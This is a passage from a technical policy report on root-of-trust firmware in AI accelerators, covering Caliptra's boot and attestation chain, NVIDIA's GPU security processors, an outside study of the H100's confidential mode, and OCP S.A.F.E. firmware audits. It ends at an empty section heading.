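# Keeping the root-of-trust firmware of AI accelerators open to review and patching

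## What root-of-trust firmware does in an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU or Google's TPU. Its compute cores do the arithmetic for training and running models. Several much smaller processors on the same chip start it up, set its clocks and voltages, manage its memory and links, and protect its cryptographic keys. Each runs firmware, which is software that runs on a chip's internal processors, below the server's operating system and drivers. People who rent time on an accelerator do not normally see this code, and often the company that owns the machine does not either.

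The root of trust is the hardware and first code that every later security check on the chip relies on. It checks the firmware that loads after it and signs reports of what the chip has loaded. An attacker who controls it can load other code and falsify the reports. Outsiders should therefore be able to review the root-of-trust firmware and confirm that the chip runs the code they reviewed, and the vendor should be able to replace that firmware when someone finds a flaw.

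The compute cores could not do this job themselves, because something has to set up the chip before they can run and because a root of trust needs isolation. Guidelines from the US standards institute NIST require that software on the host processor be unable to tamper with it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification meets this requirement with a dedicated microcontroller that other components cannot physically reach and that starts before other firmware may run. NVIDIA's security processors, covered in the next section, do comparable work on its GPUs.

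### Caliptra and its versions

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into their own products. CHIPS Alliance, the Linux Foundation's open-hardware project, hosts it and intends it for data-center chips "like CPUs, GPUs, DPUs, TPUs". SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* describes the block as a secure island inside the larger chip, with its own processor core, read-only memory and cryptographic hardware. Caliptra is the example here because its specification, circuit design and firmware are public, so anyone can follow a boot step by step.

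AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra within the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body for data-center hardware. It was released as open source on 18 October 2022, according to the founders' slides for the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2023), and joined CHIPS Alliance that December (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). The specification's revision table dates version 1.0 to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). Version 2.0 added firmware signatures made with ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant algorithm, and a larger "subsystem" around the original core (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra releases*). The circuit design for version 2.1 followed on 15 October 2025, when CHIPS Alliance also announced a key-management scheme for self-encrypting drives (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

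Work on version 2.2 was under way in 2026. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for the October OCP summit, published in August, includes talks on delivering firmware over USB 2.0 at boot, faster communication between the subsystem and the rest of the chip, and wider testing of the hardware blocks. The account below follows version 2.1, whose main specification is still a draft with open notes.

### One boot, from power-on to runtime

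Caliptra runs three pieces of code when it boots: the boot ROM, the first mutable code, and the runtime firmware. The boot ROM is the first code the chip runs, and the manufacturer builds it permanently into the silicon. The other two are mutable firmware, which an update can replace.

This code needs data that nobody can rewrite before it can check anything. The chip stores that data in fuses, which are one-time programmable bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Caliptra's fuses hold, among other things, a scrambled secret unique to each chip, a digest of the vendor's public keys, a list of keys the vendor has revoked, and a minimum firmware version number.

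The boot ROM starts by testing the cryptographic hardware with inputs whose correct outputs are stored in the ROM. It then has the hardware unscramble the chip's secret and store it in a key vault. Firmware can trigger operations that use a key in the vault but cannot read the key.

The first key pair, which the specification calls IDevID (initial device identity), comes from that secret. The holder of a private key can sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits exactly that data. During manufacture, the vendor signs a certificate for the IDevID public key to confirm that it belongs to a genuine chip. The ROM derives a second pair, LDevID (local device identity), by mixing in random bits that the chip's owner may have burned into the fuses after delivery. These bits guard against a thief who copied the factory secret while the chip was still in the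 supply chain. The ROM signs a certificate for LDevID with the IDevID private key and then erases that private key from the vault.

No replaceable code has run up to this point. Now the firmware image arrives, containing the first mutable code, the runtime firmware, and a manifest that describes them. The ROM specification, which is also part of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation, sets out the checks in order:

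1. The ROM computes a hash of the vendor's key lists in the image and compares it with the fuses. A hash is a short digest that changes if any bit of the input changes. Here it saves a lot of fuse space, since one quantum-resistant public key takes 2,592 bytes and the hash 48.
2. It confirms that the keys in use appear in those lists and that no fuse marks them as revoked.
3. It compares the owner's public keys with a second hash, if the owner has set one.
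4. It checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures on the manifest's header. Each party signs twice, once with a conventional elliptic-curve algorithm and once with a quantum-resistant one.
5. It compares the table of contents with a hash in the signed header, and the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses. The version check is the defence against rollback, the loading of an older, validly signed version with known flaws.
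6. It hashes the two programs and compares the results with the table of contents.

If any step of a cold boot (a start from power-off) fails, the firmware does not load. Only the header carries signatures. The chain of hashes links everything else to the header, so the ROM does not need to check a separate signature for each program.

Passing these checks shows that the vendor and the owner approved the code, but it does not show anyone outside the chip which approved code loaded or whether the chip started with its debugging port open. The ROM takes measurements to record this information. A measurement is a cryptographic digest of a piece of code or configuration, recorded before the code runs. Caliptra keeps measurements in registers that firmware can extend but not overwrite. To extend a register, the hardware hashes the old contents together with the new entry and stores the result,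 so the final value depends on every entry and on their order.

Into the first such register, PCR0, the ROM enters the debug state, the version numbers, the signing keys and the digest of the first mutable code. It then derives a new secret, from which the next key pair comes:

*secret for first mutable code = KDF(LDevID secret, PCR0)*

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation. The same LDevID secret with a different PCR0 gives a different key. So if someone changes one bit of the first mutable code or opens the debugging port, the chip gets a different key and cannot sign as it did before. The ROM uses LDevID to sign a certificate listing the new key and the measurements behind it, erases the LDevID private key, and jumps to the new code. The method follows an industry standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine).

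The ROM has already verified the runtime firmware, so the **first mutable code** only has to measure it into further registers, derive the next secret from its own secret and the runtime's hash, and sign a certificate for the resulting key. It passes on the new key but not its own, so if the runtime firmware turns out to be malicious, it cannot sign as the first mutable code.

The **runtime firmware** stays resident and serves the rest of the chip by storing measurements of other firmware, verifying signatures, and signing reports. A vendor can replace it while the machine is running, which the specification calls a hitless update. The ROM checks the replacement in full and also rejects it if the first mutable code or the signing keys differ from those at the last cold boot. In Caliptra, the first mutable code can change only across a cold boot, and the ROM cannot be changed.

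### The core and the subsystem around it

Caliptra's role in the rest of the accelerator depends on how the integrator, the chip company that builds the shared design into its own product, has installed it. In "passive" mode, the only part of Caliptra in the chip is its core. The chip's own ROM fetches firmware, measures it, and sends the measurement to Caliptra before running the firmware. Caliptra records each measurement it receives, but it can hold only eight before its own runtime firmware loads, and a ninth before then causes a fatal error.

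The weakness of passive mode is that the core cannot check whether the measurement it receives matches the code that then runs. CHIPS Alliance's draft lists manipulated measurements sent by the chip in its table of threats but leaves the mitigation blank. The founders' Hot Chips slides compare Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room, not how the room is decorated, but in passive mode the rest of the chip supplies the entries.

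Caliptra has more authority in subsystem mode, which adds a second microcontroller, the MCU (Manufacturer Control Unit), and controllers for fuses, life-cycle state and firmware delivery. At boot, a management controller on the server board streams in the firmware images. Caliptra's runtime firmware first authenticates a manifest for the whole chip. It then loads the MCU's firmware into memory that nothing else can write at that stage, checks its hash against the manifest, and only then sets a bit that lets the MCU run it. The MCU then fetches firmware for the chip's remaining microcontrollers and requests Caliptra's authorization for each image.

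The specification fixes the subsystem's hardware, but the integrator supplies the MCU firmware, which is specific to the platform and the chip. The integrator also builds the circuits that hold back the other microcontrollers until Caliptra authorizes them to run. CHIPS Alliance offers recommendations for these circuits, because everything outside the subsystem boundary differs from chip to chip. An accelerator can therefore contain an unmodified, fully public Caliptra core and still depend on a lot of security code that no outsider has read. Suppliers sell components for use around the core. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a Rambus product that sits beside an unmodified Caliptra core and handles the traffic between the core, the host processor and the rest of the chip.

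### Reading the record from outside

Attestation is a signed report of measurements that lets a remote party, the verifier, check what a chip has loaded. The verifier sends a random number so nobody can replay an old report. Caliptra returns a signature that covers that number, along with the certificates from each boot stage and a log of what loaded. The verifier starts from the vendor's certificate and works up through the boot stages, comparing each measurement with the reference value expected for an approved version.

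An example in CHIPS Alliance's specification shows why the report covers history as well as the present. Suppose versions A and C of the runtime firmware are good and B is bad. One chip updated from A straight to C without a restart, and another ran B in between. Both now run C, so a snapshot of their current code would be the same. But on the second chip, B could have altered measurements held in ordinary memory before C replaced it.

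Caliptra therefore keeps a second, cumulative register that only a cold boot clears. B, the bad version, could not have removed its own entry, because the first mutable code made that entry before B started. The log itself needs no protection, because the verifier replays it and compares the result with the register's value, which an altered log would not reproduce. The verifier thus learns that B has not run since power-on, but whether A and C are good can only be settled by reviewing their code.

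### Who relies on whom

Six parties have a stake in this chain, and each takes something on trust from the others.

| Party | Its part | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream project | Publishes the shared specification, circuit design and firmware | Its contributors, and integrators to use the code unchanged |
| Integrator | Builds the design into a chip, sets the factory fuses, signs firmware, supplies the MCU's code | The upstream code, and the factory that handles each chip's secret |
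| Server maker | Mounts the chip and provides the controller that delivers firmware at boot | The integrator's chip and firmware images |
| Operator | Runs the accelerators, installs updates, can add its own signature | The integrator's code, often without sight of the source, and the server maker's board |
| Tenant | Rents the accelerator and puts models and data on it | The operator and the integrator, except where attestation lets it check |
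| Outside verifier | Checks attestation reports for a tenant, auditor or regulator | The integrator's certificates, and whoever supplies the reference values |

The integrator needs the most trust, because anyone who holds a copy of a chip's factory secret can imitate that chip, correct measurements included. In subsystem mode, Caliptra can generate the secret on the chip from its own random-number source. But the specification also allows an outside machine to generate the secret and load it onto the chip, which means a copy has existed elsewhere. Operators can partly defend against this by adding random bits after delivery. They also want identities that do not derive from the vendor at all. CHIPS Alliance lists an October 2026 talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a protocol that lets operators and tenants install their own certificates on a device.

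The six are also not always separate organisations. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) slides, anyone may contribute code or integrate the design, but a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Of the four, AMD and NVIDIA sell accelerators, while Google and Microsoft run clouds and also design accelerators. The companies that govern the upstream code are therefore among its largest prospective integrators and operators, which gives them good reason to want it sound. Tenants and regulators have no vote.

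### Why neither fixed nor changeable code is safe

Code in a boot ROM cannot be changed, so if its signature check has a bug that lets unsigned firmware through, every chip with that ROM has the bug until it leaves service. This is a reason to keep the ROM small, and in the 2023 design the founders gave it 32 kilobytes, compared with 128 kilobytes of instruction memory for the firmware that loads later. The ROM still has to verify every signature on Caliptra's own firmware and derive the keys on which all later reports depend.

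The update mechanism that delivers repairs to the chip can also deliver a careless release, or a malicious one from someone who has stolen the vendor's signing key or pressured the people who hold it. The ROM cannot distinguish these from a repair, because all of them carry a valid signature. CHIPS Alliance's threat model covers this possibility. For the most valuable secrets, it assumes an attacker who controls all mutable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware. Caliptra therefore keeps the keys in a vault that firmware cannot read, and each stage loses access to the keys of the stage before.

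These measures protect the keys and the record of what ran, but they do not stop bad firmware from misusing the powers the chip gives it while it runs. The owner's signature is a more direct safeguard, because an operator that has burned the hash of its own keys into the fuses can refuse a release it distrusts. But the same fuses also block a repair, leaving the flaw open, until the operator signs it.

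## Finding which firmware enforces isolation and logging, and who can read it

An operator that wants firmware reviewed, or wants to refuse a release it distrusts, first needs a list of the code its accelerators run. For a Caliptra core, the public specification and source code provide that list. For most commercial accelerators, someone has to piece the list together from driver code, vendor documents, patents and experiments, and parts of it remain guesswork.

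The list should have an entry for every processor on the card that runs code. Each entry should record which other code the processor starts, which barriers between users it sets up, whether it holds keys or signs reports, where its firmware is stored, how updates reach it, and who can read the source. It should also record the evidence for each answer, because a vendor's specification, an experiment and a patent claim are not equally reliable.

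The security firmware on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, such as the H100 and B200, is closed, but NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel driver. The driver is the part of the operating system that loads firmware into the GPU and sends it commands. It must exchange messages with the security processors, so its code reveals a good deal about what they do.

### NVIDIA's three security processors

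The **Foundation Security Processor (FSP)** starts first. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for developers of the open-source NVIDIA driver Nova, describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust. FSP starts from a boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power and completes its own secure boot before the driver loads. Some boards add an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller that authenticates FSP's firmware before FSP's boot ROM checks it again. The external chip also controls the board's flash memory and any update to it. These details come from a reply in the NVIDIA developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reply to an NVIDIA engineer.

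The **GPU System Processor (GSP)** sets up the GPU and manages its resources, work that the driver used to do on the CPU. Its firmware comes as two images, a loader called GSP-FMC and the main program, GSP-RM. On Hopper they start as follows:

1. The driver puts both images in ordinary system memory and sends FSP a message with the loader's address, a hash, a public key and a signature.
2. FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and starts it.
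3. The loader copies the main program into the GPU's own memory, checks it in turn and starts it.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature. An attacker could send their own key with a matching signature, so FSP has to check the key against something it already holds, as Caliptra's ROM does with its fuses. FSP very probably does this, but the Linux documentation does not describe this check, and the code that would show it is closed.

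**SEC2**, the secure processor, checks and decrypts data and commands on their way into the GPU. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, it also started the boot chain. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, shows that SEC2's boot ROM verified a program on SEC2, and that program then loaded the GSP's firmware.

On Hopper and Blackwell, SEC2 matters most in confidential computing mode, which protects a tenant's data from the company that runs the server. Normally, a host administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks most of that access, and the tenant's data is kept in a protected region of GPU memory. Copy engines encrypt any data that moves from this region to unprotected memory. The copy engines and the memory management hardware also stop a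 compute engine that has used the region from reaching unprotected memory.

Circuits therefore enforce the isolation on each access, and Gu and colleagues conclude that SEC2's firmware configures those circuits and switches them on. A review of that firmware could show whether it configures them correctly, but not whether the circuits themselves are sound.

| | FSP | GSP | SEC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
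| Boot | Checks and starts the GSP's loader | Runs the loader, then the main program; starts SEC2, according to the forum reply | First link on Ampere; role on Blackwell disputed |
| Isolation | Stores the setting for confidential mode | Agrees the session keys with the driver | Sets up protected memory, checks commands, wipes memory |
| Attestation | Does the job, according to a 2023 NVIDIA talk | Builds and signs the report, according to the forum reply | Generates the report, according to Gu and colleagues |
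| Where the firmware sits | Boot ROM in the chip; the rest in flash on the board | Boot ROM in the chip; the rest in files installed with the driver | Not established for Hopper and Blackwell |
| How it is updated | Flash update, under the external root of trust where there is one | New driver release | Not established for Hopper and Blackwell |
| Public source | No | No, though the driver that loads it is public | No |

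The GSP's firmware is the easiest to check. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* gives the directory where the driver package installs the files and a command that reports the version in use. A driver update replaces the GSP firmware but not the code in flash, so a server can run a current GSP release with an old FSP release. The inventory should list the two versions separately.

Older chips give at most a hint about SEC2, because Hopper changed the boot process. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, locates Ampere-era security code in the VBIOS, the firmware stored in a ROM on the graphics card.

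The inventory should also include settings, because two GPUs with identical firmware can protect their tenants differently. FSP lets software query and change options such as confidential mode and memory error correction without a firmware update. The values persist in a store called InfoROM and take effect at later boots.

The attestation row has three answers because the sources disagree. According to a 2023 NVIDIA talk, FSP handles attestation. NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues think the evidence fits that account. According to the forum reply, one partition of the GSP's firmware builds the attestation message and another signs it. The sources also disagree about whether SEC2 has a role in starting the GSP on Blackwell. The Linux documentation says it has none on Hopper or Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that can start the GSP through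 SEC2 on Blackwell.

Gu and colleagues argue that whether FSP or SEC2 does the work makes no difference to security, because both lie inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a tenant, who has to trust both anyway. But someone planning a review needs to know which firmware can use the signing key, and on present evidence would have to ask NVIDIA for all three.

### What outsiders could learn about the H100

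The study by Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without the firmware's source code. On an AMD server, they assigned one H100 GPU to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. NVIDIA's kernel driver and the driver for memory shared between CPU and GPU were open source, so the researchers added code to track calls to the security processors. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, was closed, so they loaded modified libraries alongside it to observe it indirectly. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents and white paper. They could not observe the firmware itself, which runs inside the GPU.

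This was enough to reconstruct how the driver and the GSP create the keys. They agree on a master secret through SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices, and derive 44 session keys from it: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines.

The researchers also extracted an attestation report and its chain of five certificates. The report has room for 64 measurements, which a verifier compares with signed reference files for the GPU's driver and VBIOS versions. NVIDIA issues the certificates, publishes the reference files and runs the service that lists revoked certificates, so a match shows only that the GPU runs what NVIDIA approved.

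To test the firewall, researchers read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether these are harmless, and they called on NVIDIA to explain them. The test only read registers, so it does not show which ones a hostile host could still write to.

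They found the clearest weaknesses in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, which passes through memory the host can see:

- **Commands to the GSP** have encrypted contents but readable headers. A host can follow when commands run, and Gu and colleagues think it could reorder, repeat or drop some by changing the queue pointers.
- **Memory wiping** relies on signed instructions, so a host cannot alter them unnoticed. The signal that a wipe has finished has no such protection, and a host could tamper with it.
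- **Transfers between the CPU and the GSP** take longer when they are large, which could leak their size.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, which also issues the company's security bulletins.

The researchers could not assess the path CUDA uses for model weights and user data, which is the path that matters most to many tenants. The relevant software is closed even on the CPU side, and the paper offers only "reasoned speculation" about how the protection should work. They also could not see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 at boot. Their server did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so the experiments provide little evidence about large training jobs.

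*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a newer study from a company called Confidential.ai, measures how much confidential mode slows inference and training on up to eight B200s. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, and training lost 10–13%. The study assumes the security guarantee holds and does not test it.

### Boot measurements, event logs and workload records

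"Logging" can mean three different things on an accelerator, and they are at very different stages of development.

The attestation reports from the H100 and Caliptra both contain boot measurements. These measurements do not record what the tenant's programs did after the firmware loaded.

Devices also keep event logs, mainly for diagnosing problems. When a program on an H100 accesses memory it should not, the GPU records a fault. In confidential mode, the record goes into a buffer in protected memory, and the GSP encrypts a copy and passes it to the tenant's driver. A flaw in the GSP's firmware could therefore drop or change entries before anyone reads them.

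An outsider would not have good reason to trust these fault records in any case. The GSP and the driver derive the encryption keys from a shared secret, so a tenant that controls the driver could forge an entry. The tenant could not forge an attestation report this way, because the GPU signs it with a private key that the tenant does not have.

Recording AI workloads for outside verifiers is still only a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computation a training run used, its data and techniques, and which other chips they were connected to. The report, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop, treats feasibility as an open research question. Related proposals such as flexHEG would have a secure processor enforce rules as well as report on compliance. The CHIPS Alliance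 programme for October 2026 includes a panel on end-to-end attestation of AI workloads with Caliptra and other open components, so the industry is at least discussing the idea.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that some of these mechanisms might need no new hardware, only firmware or driver changes that build on existing secure boot. The root-of-trust firmware would then matter more, because a regulator would depend on it for evidence about the conduct of a chip's owner. A secret change to the firmware could falsify that evidence on every chip running the altered version.

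Confidential mode also makes this kind of record harder to produce. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables the usual tools for timing and profiling GPU programs because these tools could leak a tenant's data. Producing a workload record would require collecting similar information inside the protected boundary and releasing only what the verifier is entitled to see.

### What AMD, Google and Microsoft disclose

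AMD's public material on its newest accelerators covers speed in much more detail than security firmware. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly* lists a "silicon root of trust", SPDM support and a trusted execution environment (an isolated area for sensitive work) among the MI455X's features. AMD's talk on the GPU at this year's Hot Chips conference covered memory, compute and software in detail, but ServeTheHome's live report, *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), mentions confidential computing only in the closing list of themes.

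Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Linux kernel patches suggest enablement of next-gen Instinct MI400-series AI GPU* reports that patches for an unannounced chip, which may be an MI400-series accelerator or an integrated GPU, include a platform security block, PSP 15.0.8. A researcher could use AMD's Linux driver code, as Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's, to find out which messages the security block accepts.

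Google has endorsed the Caliptra design. In Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024), Google engineer Andrés Lagar-Cavilla calls Caliptra foundational to the future of confidential computing. Customers cannot learn from his statement which root of trust a particular TPU contains, or who can read its firmware.

Microsoft explains Caliptra's construction in the most detail of the three. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, lists the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in cryptographic hardware and key storage. Data-center GPUs have tens of billions of transistors, so size is unlikely to keep Caliptra out of them. The post also describes the checks before each release, including formal verification by outside firms, and says the project publishes its tests and coverage reports. Microsoft makes its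 own accelerator, Maia 200, but Bryankel does not link it to Caliptra, and Microsoft's launch post, *Maia 200*, leads with arithmetic and memory performance.

### Whether any shipping accelerator contains Caliptra

**No shipping AI accelerator has been confirmed to contain Caliptra.** Some may, since Dark Reading reported in 2024 that companies were building it into chips due from 2026, but the public statements since then do not name a specific one.

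Bryankel wrote in October 2025 of "broad adoption" of Caliptra in secure devices but named no accelerator. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a set of Microsoft slides for Hot Chips, shows Caliptra as one of five parts of Azure's security design, but the part it describes as deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025 is a different Microsoft chip that guards cryptographic keys. Axiado names a product with Caliptra 1.0 as an option, but it is a control chip for servers. AMD's "silicon root of trust" could be Caliptra or AMD's own design. The documented root of trust on Hopper and Blackwell is FSP.

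To confirm that an accelerator uses Caliptra, a buyer should ask the vendor for the exact model, the Caliptra version, and a certificate chain from a working chip. The buyer should also ask whether the chip contains only the Caliptra core or the full subsystem. A vendor's membership in the Caliptra project is weak evidence that its accelerators use Caliptra, because a company can help write the shared code for years before shipping a chip that contains it, and may then use it only in CPUs or storage drives.

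### Vendors' reasons for keeping firmware closed

NVIDIA's driver documentation and the forum reply give no reason for keeping the firmware closed. People commonly give four reasons for closed firmware in general, and some are stronger than others.

Trade secrets are a plausible reason to withhold the source code of the GSP's main program, the resource manager, which manages the whole GPU and could show competitors how NVIDIA gets its performance. Competitors already have the binary, since it comes with the driver, but source code is far easier to learn from. The reason is much weaker for code that checks signatures, derives keys and signs reports. Most of that work follows published standards, and AMD and NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, a project that gives away a complete implementation. Microsoft's founding announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*,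 argues that Caliptra is needed to make the infrastructure behind confidential computing more transparent. A vendor could publish its boot and attestation code and keep the resource manager closed, provided the two are separate enough.

A vendor cannot publish code it licenses from a supplier without the supplier's consent. Outsiders cannot tell how much of NVIDIA's or AMD's security firmware is licensed this way. This restriction justifies withholding only the supplier's files, and the vendor could still name them and publish the rest. The vendor could also negotiate publication rights for the next chip, or let reviewers read the supplier's files under a confidentiality agreement.

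**Product segmentation.** Vendors sell similar silicon at different prices and use firmware settings to separate the products. O'Gara and colleagues cite customers who bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, in breach of the terms of service. They give this as a reason for vendors to monitor their chips, but it also gives vendors a reason to hide how the restrictions work. Publishing the source would not remove those restrictions, because customers could change the code but could not sign the changed version. Publication might reveal a mistake that lets customers get around a restriction, or show them that they are paying extra for a setting. The vendor has a commercial interest in avoiding both, but neither makes the chip less secure for its users.

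Publishing source code makes flaws easier for attackers to find, but the H100 study shows that secrecy gives little protection. Eight people found unprotected headers and completion signals without seeing any firmware, and a capable attacker could do the same. Secrecy also hinders defenders, because without the firmware the team could not assess the 1,042 exposed registers or the path that carries model weights.

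The fear of publishing code is more justified for boot ROMs, because a vendor cannot patch a flaw that publication reveals. Reviewers should therefore see boot ROM code before the chip goes into production.

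## Having the firmware reviewed

Whoever reviews a boot ROM before production, or any other firmware on the inventory, needs access to the code and the skill to read it. The vendor can publish the source code or hire a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement. If nobody grants access, researchers can analyse the binary, the machine code the chip runs. A government or treaty body could also inspect the code on its own authority.

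| Way to review | Who sees what | What it can miss | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source | Anyone sees the source code and its history | Flaws nobody looks for; code the integrator adds; differences between the source and the chip's code | Enough to check any claim about the code, given the skill |
| Hired reviewer | One firm sees source, design documents and schematics | Anything outside the agreed scope or time; later versions | What the vendor agrees to release |
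| Binary analysis | Researchers see the shipped code, without comments or design documents | Code they cannot extract or decrypt; departures from the intended design | Whatever the researchers publish |
| Government or treaty inspection | Officials see what the law or treaty entitles them to see | The same as a hired reviewer, and more if the inspectors lack skill | A verdict, if the body publishes one |

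Anyone can read published source code, but someone still has to spend weeks reviewing it. Microsoft commissioned the 2023 audit of Caliptra, covered below, even though the code was public.

A confidential review avoids most of the trade-secret and licensing objections to publication, so vendors are more likely to accept one. Outsiders then have to trust the reviewer to be competent and the vendor to release unflattering results.

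Researchers can analyse a firmware binary without anyone's consent, and their analysis also covers mistakes that the compiler or the build process introduced. They can copy NVIDIA's GSP firmware from the driver package, but they would have to extract FSP's code from the hardware before analysing it. They also have to guess what the designers intended, which makes some design errors hard to recognise.

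No government is publicly known to inspect accelerator firmware today. A government inspector with legal powers could demand files that a vendor would leave out of a commercial review, which matters most if the vendor is suspected of hiding something. However, some of the people best able to do this work are in intelligence agencies, which may prefer to keep a flaw secret so they can exploit it. A treaty body would also have to decide which members' experts may see the code, and the vendor's home state might object to some of them. The members might agree to publish only a signed statement that identifies the exact firmware and lists its known flaws, without source code. The data-center industry already has a format for such a statement.

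### How a S.A.F.E. review works

The Open Compute Project launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023 to standardise confidential firmware reviews. Until then, only some of a vendor's customers saw audit results, according to Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*. Under S.A.F.E., a vendor commissions one review and can share the outcome with all its customers. A customer can also ask for a review.

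The vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) describes how firms join the list. A technical committee judges applicants mainly on sample reports, puts new reviewers on a year's probation, and can suspend reviewers at any time. A reviewer may not be under the control of a company it audits, or have ties to a firm that sells exploits. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but reviewers still depend on vendors for repeat business. Some reviewers, including NCC Group and IOActive, also helped write the programme's rules.

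The review starts with a **threat model**, a document that lists the firmware's security objectives, the likely attackers, every interface they could reach, and the assets to protect, such as secret keys and fuse settings. If the vendor already has one, the reviewer checks it for gaps; otherwise, the reviewer writes one. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), the vendor also supplies internal design documents, circuit schematics and access to its engineers.

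The reviewer then works within one of three scopes, each of which includes the ones before it:

- **Scope 1, code and architecture.** The reviewer reads the source of the ROM and the mutable firmware. The main targets are ways around secure boot, built-in passwords or keys, memory errors, leftover debugging access and misused cryptography. The reviewer also describes sensitive functions, such as remote updates and logging, so that customers can decide how to restrict them.
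- **Scope 2, trust boundaries.** The reviewer examines how the parts of a device rely on one another. In one device, Kondziela's team at NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment, which let an attacker use one to exploit the other.
- **Scope 3, physical attacks.** The reviewer tests whether someone holding the device can extract keys by measuring its power use, or disturb its circuits so that it skips a check. The same team tried this on a device's main chip and soon showed that an attack on secure boot was plausible.

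A chip can need reviews at more than one scope. The Open Compute Project gives the example of a CPU whose root of trust gets a scope 3 review while its application cores get a scope 2 review. By the same reasoning, FSP on an NVIDIA GPU would need scope 3. The GSP and SEC2 would need at least scope 2, because the separation between tenants depends on how they work together.

At the end, the reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report with a risk estimate, a severity score on the standard CVSS scale from 0 to 10, and a recommended repair for each flaw. The report also records the effort spent and any areas the reviewer could not cover. A confidentiality agreement usually keeps it private. After the vendor makes its repairs, the reviewer retests the firmware to confirm that they work.

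If the vendor asks for one, the reviewer then issues a **short-form report**. This signed, machine-readable file states the review's scope, identifies the firmware by its hash, and lists each vulnerability with a score and a brief summary. Because the report includes the hash, a verifier can look up the measurement a chip reports during attestation and see whether anyone has reviewed that firmware. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) says Intel planned to demonstrate such a lookup in October 2023.

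**Later versions** need their own reviews, because the framework requires one for every production version of a device's firmware. The vendor describes the changes to the reviewer, who concentrates on the added features. This keeps repeat reviews affordable, but a flaw the first reviewer missed in old code could easily survive several more reviews.

### What a published report tells a buyer

**A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result.** A vendor can claim S.A.F.E. endorsement for firmware with serious open flaws, provided it publishes a report that lists them. The reviewer can refuse to issue the short-form report if the vendor withheld too much information for a proper review. Virtium, which makes storage drives, advertises one as "OCP S.A.F.E. Certified", and a buyer could easily take that to mean the drive met a set standard.

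**The vendor decides whether to publish.** If a product has no published report, a buyer cannot tell whether nobody reviewed it or the vendor disliked the results. A published report can also be incomplete, because the framework lets a vendor leave out, typically for up to 90 days, flaws that take a long time to fix, even though Bryankel calls the short reports unredacted. The vendor can instead hold back the whole report until it has dealt with those flaws.

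The public announcements name only one AI accelerator, AMD's Instinct MI300X. In October 2023, Bryankel reported that AMD was among the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short-form audit, for that product line. It is unclear from "prototype" how complete the published audit was, and the announcement does not list which of the GPU's firmware it covered. Other published reports cover other server parts, including a solid-state drive from SK hynix. In 2024, AMI completed reviews of two products, one that starts a server and one that manages it remotely.

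Flaws disclosed later in the MI300X show why the audit's coverage matters. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three flaws, one of high severity, in the accelerator's Satellite Management Controller. An attacker could use them to crash services or corrupt data. The reviewer may have missed these flaws in the 2023 audit, but could not have found them if the audit excluded that controller's firmware or if a later version introduced them.

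Reviewers expect more vendors to take part. IOActive's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 OCP APAC Summit* (2026) describes growing interest among device makers at the August meeting in Taipei. IOActive sells these reviews and gives no figures, so this is only weak evidence that reports on accelerators will follow.

### What S.O.L.I.D. adds

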